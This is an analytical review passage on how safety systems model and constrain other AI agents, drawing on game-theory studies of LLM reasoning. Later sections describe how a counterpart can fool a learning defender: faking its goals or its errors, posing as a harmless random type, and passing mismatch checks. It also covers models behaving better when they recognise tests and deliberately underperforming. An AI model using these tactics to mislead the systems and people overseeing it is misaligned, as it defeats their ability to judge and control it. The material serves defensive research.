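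Reid and colleagues advise organisations in open environments to make a worst-case assumption about goals, namely that any outside agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. Evidence of good behaviour takes many interactions to build up, and a hostile agent can fake that evidence.

An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow job, such as giving standard answers to customers or helping them choose from a catalogue. The agent then has few ways to cause harm, even if someone manipulates it. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes the agent much less useful for general work.

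An organisation that wants a more capable agent can join voluntary systems for checking identities and reputations. It should still set rules for which agents its own may deal with, how much may be at stake, what proof of identity to require and when to withdraw. Hard limits on spending and the number of actions add protection, although Reid and colleagues admit that deciding where to set them is difficult.

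The infrastructure for this second option is immature. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but no widely trusted body issues them to all agents, so an agent that cheats can return under another name. Withdrawing an identity is also hard without a central authority to announce that it is no longer valid. Some systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, but these work poorly for long-running agents.

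Reputation systems are also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities that vouch for one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. If each identity were tied to a verified person or organisation, a reputation system could ignore praise from the same source. Language models that summarise reviews also tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that had solved both problems.

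Safety measures can also conflict with what makes agents useful. Agents may communicate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot read, but human overseers need to understand their messages. Agents have to share information to coordinate, and may reveal private details when they do. Human review of important decisions makes a system slower and harder to scale.

### Setting the limits

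Deciding what to allow still requires estimating what the other agent might do. The braking limit of 8 m/s² is one such estimate, and an operator's belief that an agent can do little harm with permission to read certain files and send messages is another. A more capable agent might find a harmful way to combine those permissions. Reid and colleagues recommend having testers take the agent's place and try to break out of its restrictions, but the result depends on how good the testers are, just as MaMa's results depended on the attacking model.

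Limiting what another agent can do usually requires less knowledge than forecasting what it will do. A company that sets a spending limit of $10,000 needs to know how much it can afford to lose, but not how well the seller bargains or whether the seller is lying. A company can also examine its own systems more easily than another agent's abilities. Reid and colleagues explain that a single example proves an agent can do something, but proving that it can't would require exhaustive tests of an agent that may be hiding its abilities.

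This reply is convincing when money is at risk, because the company can add up the possible losses. It is weaker for secrets, since the company cannot take back information that an outside agent has already read.

Even a simple spending limit can fail if the system doesn't enforce it when the agent commits to a deal. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. Another check just before the agreement would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel the deal.

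Limits per agent also do little against someone who controls many agents. If the 17,000 people on Moltbook ran all 1.5 million agents, they would have an average of about 88 each. A marketplace that limited each agent to $100 would allow an owner with 88 agents $8,800. To set a meaningful limit, the marketplace would have to know which agents belonged to the same owner.

Prediction remains useful within the limits. Reid and colleagues note that an agent needs some model of how others will behave to plan at all. A purchasing agent that cannot spend more than $10,000 still has to judge whether the seller would accept less than the $9,000 asking price.

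## Whether models of limited reasoning predict AI agents

A safety system that plans around a counterpart's limited reasoning needs a model that fits that counterpart, whether or not the system also caps its losses. Economists built level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models to describe people, but researchers have also fitted all three to language models. The results vary widely with the game, the prompt and the model version.

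### When two depths look the same

Observers must infer an agent's depth of reasoning from its moves, but in many games several levels of reasoning produce the same move. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, using a simplified version of a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth in language models. Two agents each claim part of a pool of items. If the pool can cover both claims, each agent gets what it claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

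Suppose there are ten identical items and a level-0 agent claims seven. A level-1 agent's best response is to claim the other three. A level-2 agent expects a claim of three, so it claims seven, like the level-0 agent. The claims keep alternating, so a claim of seven could come from an agent that ignores the other side or from one that reasons two, four or six steps deep. Observing more claims of seven would not resolve the ambiguity.

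The two-server game has the same problem. Attackers at levels 1, 4 and 5 all attack payments, and a random attacker does so half the time. The problem does little harm as long as the game stays the same, since the gatekeeper's best reply to an attack on payments doesn't depend on the reasoning behind it. It matters when a safety system uses the fitted level to forecast the agent's moves in a different game, where attackers at levels 1, 4 and 5 may act differently.

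Write a(k) for the action of a level-k player. Zhang and Sarkar point out that a game can measure depth up to K only if

a(j) ≠ a(k) for any two different levels j and k from 0 to K.

If a game has finitely many actions, the sequence must repeat eventually, so every such game has a greatest depth that it can measure.

### Four games that separate the depths

Zhang and Sarkar designed four games that meet this condition up to depth 9 or 10.

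- In a modified "11–20" game, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and score that number, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's or 8 if it is exactly 1 below. Level 0 picks 70, level 1 picks 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.
- In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. Level 0 bids 0 and each further level bids 1 more.
- In a demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If they ask for too much between them, the one who asked for less gets 80% of its demand and the other gets nothing. Demands fall by 1 per level from 20 to 11, then drop to 9 at level 10.
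- In a ring of five players, the choices run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on. In the other three games a player could get most of the answers by continuing a simple pattern, but here the jump from 11 to 18 breaks it.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with 20 trials for each combination of game, condition and opponent level. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, and the correct answer was the action one level higher. In the other, the prompt didn't mention levels, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The researchers generated these moves with a quantal response rule, so the opponent sometimes erred. The table shows the range across the four models at the highest of three settings for the opponent's precision.

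| Game | Told the level: exact | Told the level: within one | Shown 30 moves: exact | Shown 30 moves: within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 95.5–99.5% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 95.5–100% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 89–94% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they usually came within one step of the right depth, even at depths far beyond the one or two steps typical of people. Most of the low scores for exact depth belong to Sonnet 4.6, which worked out each step correctly but tended to stop one level short when the target was above 4. The descriptions switched from ordinary words to numbered levels at the same point, so either the wording or the depth could explain this.

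These models therefore have no single depth of reasoning. The same model played level 2 after one description and level 9 after another. A safety system usually can't see what its counterpart has been told, and a depth it measured under one set of instructions may not apply under another.

The results for past moves look much worse, but the scoring may explain a good part of the drop. Zhang and Sarkar accepted only the best response to the opponent's intended move. Against an opponent who makes errors, a different reply can earn more on average, as their formula for generating the moves shows. In the auction, a level-5 opponent bids 5 only 63% of the time and usually bids higher when it errs. The accepted answer, a bid of 6, earns 3.0 on average, while a bid of 7 earns 3.9. In the demand game, a level-5 opponent makes its intended demand of 15 only 49% of the time and usually asks for less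 when it errs. The accepted answer, a demand of 14, earns 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 earns 8.4.

This fits the pattern in the table. The models did best in the modified 11–20 game, where a level-5 opponent makes its intended move 93% of the time. They were often off by one level in the auction and by more in the demand game, as expected if they were replying sensibly to the opponents' errors. Sensible replies to errors may also explain a result that Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the level-0 choice. Against level-9 opponents in the modified 11–20 game, the models answered 70 in 64 of 80 trials, when the accepted answer was 50. But this opponent makes its intended move only 76% of the time, so 50 earns 68.3 on average, while 70 always earns 70.

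The low scores are thus weaker evidence of misreading than they first appear, but a safety system built on a language model could still misread its counterpart. A system that counts past moves and picks the best reply may do well without working out why the opponent made them, but it will be unprepared when the game changes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its own choice in only 6% of these trials, and DeepSeek in 66%. All four models scored higher in the trials where they wrote this. An observer who inferred depth of reasoning from the replies would also go wrong, because a demand of 12 looks like level 8 but can result from simple counting.

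### Levels that change with the conditions

Researchers who do not tell the models how deeply to reason have found much lower levels. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, play 15 small games for 30 rounds each. In the basic condition, the models' average levels ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 under a level-k model and from 0.4 to 1.2 under a cognitive hierarchy. These models are now several generations old, and the prompt required them to answer with only a number, so they could not write out their reasoning first.

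A model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that their measure is robust. In the basic condition, however, the prompt contained nothing about the opponent or earlier rounds, so the models had nothing to react to. Other changes had larger effects. Seeing the history of play raised DeepSeek's level from 0.66 to 1.46, but GPT-4o's only from 1.10 to 1.18. A conversation with an advisor, played by the same type of model, lowered Qwen-max's level from 0.68 to 0.27. The ranking also depended on the theory. In the basic condition, Llama had the highest level of the six models under level-k, at 1.13, but under the cognitive hierarchy its level was 0.75, far below GPT-4o's 1.25.

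A small change in the prompt can even change which kind of theory best fits a language model's behaviour. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games. In the first, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer decides whether to inspect. With an ordinary prompt, a theory in which the player learns from its own payoffs and ignores the employer fitted GPT-4.1 best. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice first, the best fit, as for people, was a theory in which the player also considers how its choices affect the employer's expectations. GPT-4.1's average earnings rose from 18.5 to 27.8 a round, which was not significantly different from the human average.

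The theory that best fits an AI agent's behavior can still predict it poorly. Sohail and colleagues checked this by simulating players that followed the best-fitting theory. For GPT-4.1 with the ordinary prompt, the simulated employee worked in 59% of rounds, but GPT-4.1 itself had worked in 5%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 66% and 1%. A safety system that relied on either fit would have greatly overestimated how often the employee worked.

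The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the usual names, against programs that played at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three, and it did better against the higher-level ones. Its choices suggested that it played one level above whichever program it faced, so a forecast that assumed a fixed level would fail as soon as its opponent changed. The comparison with people is not quite even, because the models could see the last ten rounds and people had to remember them. A theory that fits a model's play in one game may reveal little about its play in another. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek seemed to learn only from its payoffs in the inspection game, but in rock-paper-scissors its choices best fit a theory in which the player keeps track of the opponent's depth of reasoning.

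Other models seem not to adapt at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, sampling temperature, numerical precision, training and wording. In one game, four players each decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot in each of ten rounds, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. A purely selfish player contributes nothing. In an earlier experiment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size.

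The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Yet it generally kept contributing in an announced last round, when a selfish player has no reason to. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level associated with a type of game and then stick to it. Alternatively, the model may value cooperation, in which case its last-round contributions reflect its goals and are little evidence of how deeply it reasons. Teo also notes that another study found last-round defection in more capable models.

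Teo's other game was Nagel's guessing game with p = 2/3. The largest model guessed about 44.4 at every temperature. That is two steps of reasoning from a starting point of 100 but less than one step from 50, so the model's level depends on which starting point is assumed. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when its weights were stored with four bits each and about 44.5 with eight bits. The first guess looks like almost perfect equilibrium reasoning, but Teo treats it as a side effect of the compression. Precision had no systematic effect across the 360 combinations, but a safety system has to deal with one particular version of an agent, which may be an exception.

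### Familiar games and unfamiliar ones

Many classic games have appeared in textbooks and papers for decades, so a language model may know the answers from its training data. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. The model gave the right answers for well-known games. The researchers then generated random zero-sum games, without names or stories, and asked it for an equilibrium strategy for each side. An answer counted as a success if its exploitability, adjusted for the size of the payoffs, was below 0.10. The model had four attempts at each game, and the best one counted.

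| Method | 2 actions each | 3 actions each | 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Best single action by the maximin rule | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The untrained model did worse than the simple maximin rule. Showing it solved examples lowered its performance further, perhaps because it copied their form without doing the calculation. Training on games with two or three actions per player helped a lot, even in larger games it had not trained on. With a single attempt, the trained model succeeded in 33% of the five-action games and the untrained model in none.

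Some failures may have come from the required answer format rather than the reasoning. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a readable answer only 8% of the time, so Nie and colleagues do not treat its result as a test of reasoning. They also present their findings as specific to this setting. An agent that can run code could avoid the difficulty by using a standard solver, which finds the game's equilibrium every time.

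These results suggest that a safety system could either overestimate or underestimate another agent. If it tests the agent on the prisoner's dilemma or the usual guessing game, it may credit the agent with skill that disappears in an unfamiliar negotiation, and be too cautious as a result. If it tests the agent on unfamiliar games without tools, it may underestimate what the agent can do after further training or with a solver.

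### Whether precision carries over

Fitting λ has its own problems. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ for several models in a bluffing game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. Estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, λ was practically zero for every model with usable data. That would mean the models chose at random, but they cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten.

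The payoffs that the researchers assumed in this second game mostly favoured defection, so the theory could explain steady cooperation only as noise. As with the attacker who valued the logs, a very low λ can mean that the observer is wrong about the agent's goals.

Even in the bluffing game, λ did little to improve predictions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that a single number, each model's usual rate of bluffing, predicted new choices at least as well as any quantal response or equilibrium model they tried. They had also calculated λ using payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. A model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, affects its choices in much the same way as λ does. A company that changed the temperature would therefore change the fitted λ even if the model's preferences stayed the same.

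Wording mattered for one of the two models tested with different prompts. When holding a number of 3 or less, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original instructions and 65% to 67% with two rewritten versions of the same rules. Claude Haiku stayed between 58% and 59%. The versions were not perfectly equivalent, because only the original used the word "bluff" and the rewritten ones displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently. A counterpart's operator could easily make changes of that size without considering them important.

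In the first release of the same study, a limit on output length left some models with no room to answer, and the program silently recorded a fixed move for them. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns in the bluffing game. A similar problem produced the λ of 1.10 reported for Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers withdrew that estimate because it reflected the recording software rather than the model's choices.

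Some of the theory may also need to change for AI agents. In a quantal response equilibrium, players randomise independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let players' choices depend on one another instead. They collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5. Their theory fitted games between AI systems better overall, while the ordinary version did better in games they constructed by pairing human and AI choices. These comparisons use each theory's best fit to past play, and fitting past play is easier than forecasting. The new theory also has a separate parameter for each action of each player, which gives it more freedom to match the data.

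### What would show that a fit carries over

At present, a safety system has no good reason to assume that a level or a λ measured in one setting applies in another. Some agents behave consistently, as Claude Haiku did when the wording changed, but an operator can learn this only by testing the particular agent.

Matching behaviour across many games is not enough either. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, fitted a model with both levels of reasoning and errors to choices in 144 games. The games cover every way that two players with two actions each can rank the four outcomes without ties. The fit placed Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen 2.5 near level 1, as it did people, and placed GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, at 2.07.

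The researchers could tell from the models' internal activity which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but not which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. A level-1 player doesn't need to know the opponent's favoured action, because it assumes that the opponent chooses at random. The two versions of Qwen made almost identical choices, but the internal signal for the payoffs helped to predict choices only in the version trained to follow instructions. Two agents with the same fitted level may therefore reach their decisions in different ways and could behave differently in untested settings.

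A convincing test would estimate an agent's level and λ from one set of games and prompts, then use those values unchanged to predict its choices with new wording, in an unfamiliar game and after a model update. Camerer and colleagues tested τ in a similar way on new experiments with people. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also held back some choices for testing, but those came from the same game.

The games in such a test should be ones where agents reasoning to different relevant depths would choose different actions. The payoffs should be on the same scale, or the evaluator should adjust λ for the difference. The evaluator should also compare the forecast with a simple one based on, for example, how often the agent has taken each action, and check that simulated agents with the fitted parameters behave like the real one. Tests with and without tools, and with different amounts of time to reason,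 would show how much the agent's depth of reasoning can change. The results would still apply only to an agent playing as well as it could.

The accuracy a forecast needs depends on how much the safety system stands to gain from using it. The gatekeeper that planned for λ = 0.5 risked about 0.26 to save about 0.1. If every wrong forecast led to the worst case, the forecast would have to be right about three times out of four to be worth using. GPT-4o-mini's original bluffing rate would not meet that standard, because it did not hold for either of the two rewritten prompts.

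For an operator who cannot get such evidence, assuming a higher level than the one measured is not a reliable precaution. A higher level may call for a different response rather than a more cautious one, and in the two-server game overestimating the attacker's level can lead to greater losses than underestimating it. When the level is uncertain, it is safer to raise q or lower ε, which moves the gatekeeper back towards maximin.

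## Whether a counterpart can exploit the model held of it

A fitted level or λ describes how an agent played while the safety system was observing it. An agent that knows the system is learning from its behaviour can make mistakes on purpose, or act as if it had a different goal, and then exploit the system once it has adapted to the false model.

To keep up the pretence, an agent usually has to pass up its best actions for a while. An attacker with only one chance gains nothing by doing this. It makes sense mainly for an agent that expects to meet the same system again and knows roughly how the system will react to what it learns.

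### Pretending to have other goals

A defender in a Stackelberg game needs to know the attacker's payoffs. If it doesn't know them, it can try to learn them by committing to different patrol strategies and noting which target the attacker picks each time. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) points out that such methods depend on the attacker behaving truthfully. In imitative deception, the attacker chooses a false set of payoffs and consistently acts as if they were its own.

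An example comes from Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*. A defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if the attacker strikes a target without a guard. The attacker gains 3 from an unguarded A, 1 from an unguarded B, and nothing if the guard is there. If the defender guards A with probability g and B with probability 1 − g, the attacker expects

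3(1 − g) from attacking A and g from attacking B.

A defender who knows these payoffs sets g = 3/4, which makes both attacks worth 3/4 to the attacker. The standard assumption is that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender, because the defender could make the attacker prefer that target with a tiny change in g. The attacker therefore strikes A, and the defender loses 1/4 on average.

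Suppose the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1. Whenever the defender tries a strategy, the attacker strikes the less protected target. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and sets g = 1/2. An attack on A is then worth 3/2 to the attacker, twice as much as before, and the defender's average loss doubles to 1/2. The defender can't detect the deception from the attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who really valued A at 1 would act the same way.

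The defender could also have guaranteed a loss of no more than 1/2 by playing maximin, without observing anyone. Gan and colleagues proved that in security games of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any payoffs does best by leading the defender to a maximin strategy, usually by posing as an enemy who gains exactly what the defender loses. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, proved the same result and gave an intuition for it. The defender will move some protection to the attacked target if an attack there hurts it more than an attack on another target it protects would. The attacker therefore needs an arrangement that gives the defender no reason to do this. Of these, it prefers the one that leaves its own target least protected, which is the maximin arrangement.

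In a three-target example from Nguyen and Xu, a defender facing an honest attacker guards each target a third of the time. By lying, the attacker gets the defender to remove all protection from target 3, then strikes it and raises its payoff from 1/3 to 1.

Even so, an attacker that keeps acting on its false payoffs can take away everything the defender hoped to gain by learning, but no more. A defender that has learned those payoffs correctly is making its best commitment against the behaviour it actually meets, so it cannot do worse than its security level. If the game is already zero-sum, the attacker gains nothing by lying.

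In mixed-motive games, the best lie can be to seem stubborn instead of hostile. Nguyen and Xu use a game in which two people want to go out together, but the leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. Each gets 2 from going together to their own favourite, 1 from going together to the other event, and 0 from going alone. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to opera and gets 2. A follower who pretends to go to basketball whatever the leader does can make the leader commit to basketball, so that the follower gets 2 and the leader gets 1. A selling agent could do the same by pretending that it would never accept less than a certain price.

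A safety system should not assume that such lies are too hard to compute. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under several assumptions about how the leader learns, the follower can always compute false payoffs that are optimal or nearly optimal. The follower may not need to know the leader's payoffs in advance. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes a patient follower that first explores those payoffs and then settles on the best manipulation.

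Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for turning what it learns into a strategy. In their example, a defender who learns that equal protection is best could guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who falsely claims to value both targets equally would then have to strike B to avoid revealing the lie, gaining about 1/2 instead of the 3/4 it would have got by being honest. In randomly generated games, such policies gave the defender significantly better results than ignoring the possibility of manipulation. They work only if the attacker knows the policy and cares about maintaining the deception.

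### Pretending to make mistakes

A defender who fits a quantal response model can also be exploited by an attacker who makes mistakes on purpose. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2021) studies a defender that knows the attackers' payoffs but not how precisely they choose. The defender cannot tell the attackers apart, much as park rangers cannot tell which poacher set a trap, so it fits a single precision parameter, λ, to all the attacks. One attacker is perfectly rational and chooses its early attacks to distort this estimate. In the experiments, this attacker gained significantly and the defender lost significantly, even though the attacker controlled only some of the data.

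The two-server game shows how this could happen. Suppose the gatekeeper inspects each server half the time while it collects data. Two-thirds of the attacks come from honest attackers with λ = 0.5, who choose payments 82% of the time. The rest come from a single attacker who never makes mistakes. If it simply did the most damage it could, it would always attack payments, and the gatekeeper would estimate λ at about 0.66 and set c at about 0.76.

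If the attacker instead attacks only the logs during this period, payments receives 55% of all attacks and the estimate of λ falls to 0.06. The gatekeeper concludes that it faces people who choose almost at random, so it always inspects payments and expects to lose 2.24. The rational attacker can then attack the logs every time without being stopped, and even the honest attackers choose the logs 88% of the time. The gatekeeper actually loses 3.68 on average, more than the 2.86 it would have lost by collecting no data and using the maximin strategy.

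The attacker has to do less damage at first for the deception to work. Each early attack on the logs causes expected damage of 2 instead of 5, and each later attack causes only about 1 more than it would have without the deception, so the attacker needs slightly more than three later attacks to make up for each early one. The gatekeeper could also notice the deception, because 92% of the later attacks hit the logs, while its model predicted 56%. In the game that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the defender learns only once, before it plans, so it cannot correct its mistake.

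Even if the gatekeeper noticed nothing, a cap of ε = 0.5 would have kept its average loss to at most 3.36.

If the other side is honest, its errors make its payoffs easier to learn. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) calls this the blessing of bounded rationality. A perfectly rational follower reveals only which action it likes best, while one that makes quantal errors also reveals by how much, because it chooses two actions almost equally often only if it values them almost equally. If the leader could observe the exact probabilities of the follower's choices, it would need to try only as many strategies as it has actions to learn all the payoff differences that matter, which for the gatekeeper means two inspection rates. With perfectly rational followers, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game in the worst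 case.

However, these results assume that the follower's errors follow the quantal response formula. The more a safety system infers from small differences in choice frequencies, the more false information a deliberate deceiver can convey through them.

### Why a shallow reasoner cannot recognise a deeper one

A counterpart can also exploit the limited depth of the safety system's reasoning. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study this in *ℵ-IPOMDP* with simulated agents that differ in their depth of mentalising, the number of layers of beliefs about beliefs an agent can handle.

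In their numbering, an agent of depth −1 reacts to what happens without treating the other side's actions as choices. An agent of depth 0 assumes the other agent has depth −1 and infers that agent's type from its actions. An agent of depth 1 models a depth-0 agent, including what that agent currently believes, so it can predict how each of its own actions will change those beliefs.

An agent of depth k therefore cannot represent one of depth k + 1, because it would have to model an agent that simulates all of the first agent's reasoning. If it gained that ability, it would itself be a deeper reasoner, and it would still be unable to represent an agent one level deeper. More data doesn't help either, because Bayesian updating only shifts probability between the types on the agent's list. The agent will always mistake an opponent that is not on the list for one that is.

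Alon and colleagues demonstrate the consequences in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, the sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the unit as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver has depth 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two each want to keep more than a minimum amount, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They start with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses, so the receiver does best against them by refusing low offers until the offers stop improving. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer from it.

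A sender of depth 1 exploits this difference. Its first offer is fairly generous, which neither of the calculating types would be likely to make, so the receiver decides that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The low offers alone cannot make the random type look less likely than before. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, so twelve stingy offers in a row have the same probability, (1/11)¹², as any other sequence of twelve. On average, the deceptive sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its minimum was 0.1, and 70% more if its minimum was 0.5.

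The trick works only if there is a harmless type to imitate. Here, it works because the receiver believes that some senders are random and can't be influenced. If a safety system allows for careless or faulty agents, a deceiver can similarly pose as one of them.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can protect itself without understanding the trick. It has effectively been told to expect random offers averaging one half, but it receives a long run of small ones. Alon and colleagues base a defence on this kind of mismatch, and assume that the sender knows exactly how the checks work.

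1. For each type of sender on its list, the receiver simulates 200 versions of the game up to the current round.
2. It compresses the actual sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and does the same with the simulated sequences. A sender that keeps repeating an offer produces a sequence that compresses unusually well. The type fails if the actual compression ratio lies outside the range between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios.
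3. It compares its total reward so far with the simulated totals. The type also fails if the reward lies outside the range between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles.
4. A type that fails either check in any round stays off the list for the rest of the game.
5. While at least one type remains, the receiver plays as usual. Once none remains, it stops relying on its model.

When moves in a game do not depend on earlier ones, a simpler check can replace the compression step. It tests whether an action's observed frequency differs from its predicted frequency by at most a fraction δ of the prediction.

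The agent's response to an alarm depends on the game. In a zero-sum game it plays a minimax strategy, and as the receiver in the ultimatum game it refuses every later offer. Refusing hurts the receiver as well as the sender, but a sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusals and has a reason to avoid them.

Senders still posed as random, but they now varied their offers and made some larger ones to stay within the permitted ranges. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

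A smaller gap does not always mean that the receiver is better off, because the gap also shrinks when both sides lose. Against the sender with a minimum of 0.1, the best settings raised the receiver's reward from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round. The sender with a minimum of 0.5 had little to gain from offers that would pass the checks, and it usually triggered the refusal early. The receiver then averaged less than 0.1 per round, except at the loosest settings. This kind of threat protects a safety system that can do without the counterpart, but is less useful to one that needs its cooperation.

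In the zero-sum version, deceivers can need protection too. Each round, one player picks a row and the other a column from one of two payoff tables, which list different payments from the column player to the row player. Only the row player may know which table applies, and both learn their results at the end.

| First table | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

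An honest row player chooses Top in this table and Bottom in the other. A depth-1 row player starts with Bottom, so a depth-0 column player believes that the other table applies. It picks Left, which would lose it nothing in that table but loses it 4 in this one. A depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and picks Right, which wins it 2 whenever the row player chooses Bottom. The depth-1 row player cannot model such an opponent and attributes the unexpected choice to chance. With the defence in place, it notices that the column player's behaviour is not typical of any type it knows and switches to Top, its minimax choice. The column player then does best by choosing Middle, and neither player gains anything from the other.

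### The cost of false alarms

The defence often punishes senders that really are random. According to Alon and colleagues, the probability of a false alarm during the game was below one half at the loosest settings and close to 1 at the strictest. Even at the loosest settings, the receiver's average reward per round with such a sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4.

The design of the checks explains much of this. With ω = 0.1, the receiver accepts only rewards between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so even with an honest sender of the expected type, the reward will fall outside that range in about 20% of rounds. With ω = 0.3, this rises to about 60%. The receiver repeats the check in all 12 rounds, and a single failure is final. It also raises the alarm when it earns more than expected, although Alon and colleagues note that the alarm could be set to react only to low rewards.

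No single setting did best against all the senders. Stricter checks limit a deceiver more but also end more relationships with honest senders. The receiver cannot adjust the checks by studying deceivers, because by assumption it has no model of one.

False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because every honest sender in these simulations exactly matched a type on the receiver's list, and fitted models of language-model agents are much less accurate. An alarm triggered by any agent the receiver cannot model would go off for many that are merely unfamiliar. It would be a poor reason to refuse cooperation permanently, but a reasonable one to return to the maximin strategy temporarily or ask a person to review the case.

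Checking what each side stands to gain or lose, as well as how a counterpart behaves, may reduce false alarms. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people deceiving one another in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Their program extracts the deal proposed in a message, uses agents trained on the game to estimate its value to each side, and combines these estimates with features of the text. It detected lies with high precision, while a language model used for comparison flagged many true messages as deceptive. The researchers suggest using such a detector to slow people down so they can question a suspicious proposal. This would only briefly delay an honest partner, which is much less harmful than refusing them permanently.

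Detection also fails against a deceiver that imitates an honest type closely enough to pass every check. Such a deceiver has to give up some of its gain, because the victim can eventually detect that its rewards are much lower than expected. But that protection is weak if the deceiver needs only one harmful action. An agent that behaved perfectly for 11 rounds would look entirely typical until it caused a disaster in the twelfth.

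### Models that recognise a test

A safety system's data on an AI agent will often come from tests, and language models can often tell when they are being tested. When OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research tested models for covert rule-breaking in 2025, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking, and that models misbehaved more when they did not think anyone was evaluating them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement after safety training came from the models recognising the tests.

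This can happen without a plan to deceive. A model may have learned that certain kinds of prompt call for careful behaviour, much as other changes in wording can affect how often a model bluffs. The reason makes little difference to a forecast. If an agent behaves differently when it sees signs of a test, a level or λ fitted to test data describes only how it behaves when it sees those signs.

More test data will not correct the error and can make it worse. Johanson and Bowling's rule puts more weight on the model as observations accumulate, whether or not the agent thought those observations mattered. A system that followed the rule would become steadily more confident in a model of how the agent behaves when it is being tested.

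The direction of the error depends on how the agent changes its behaviour during tests. An agent that avoids harmful actions will seem to have safer goals than it does. One that deliberately performs badly will seem less able than it is, and a safety system that relaxes its defences in response may then underestimate it. An agent that tries harder in tests than in ordinary work would instead make the system too cautious.

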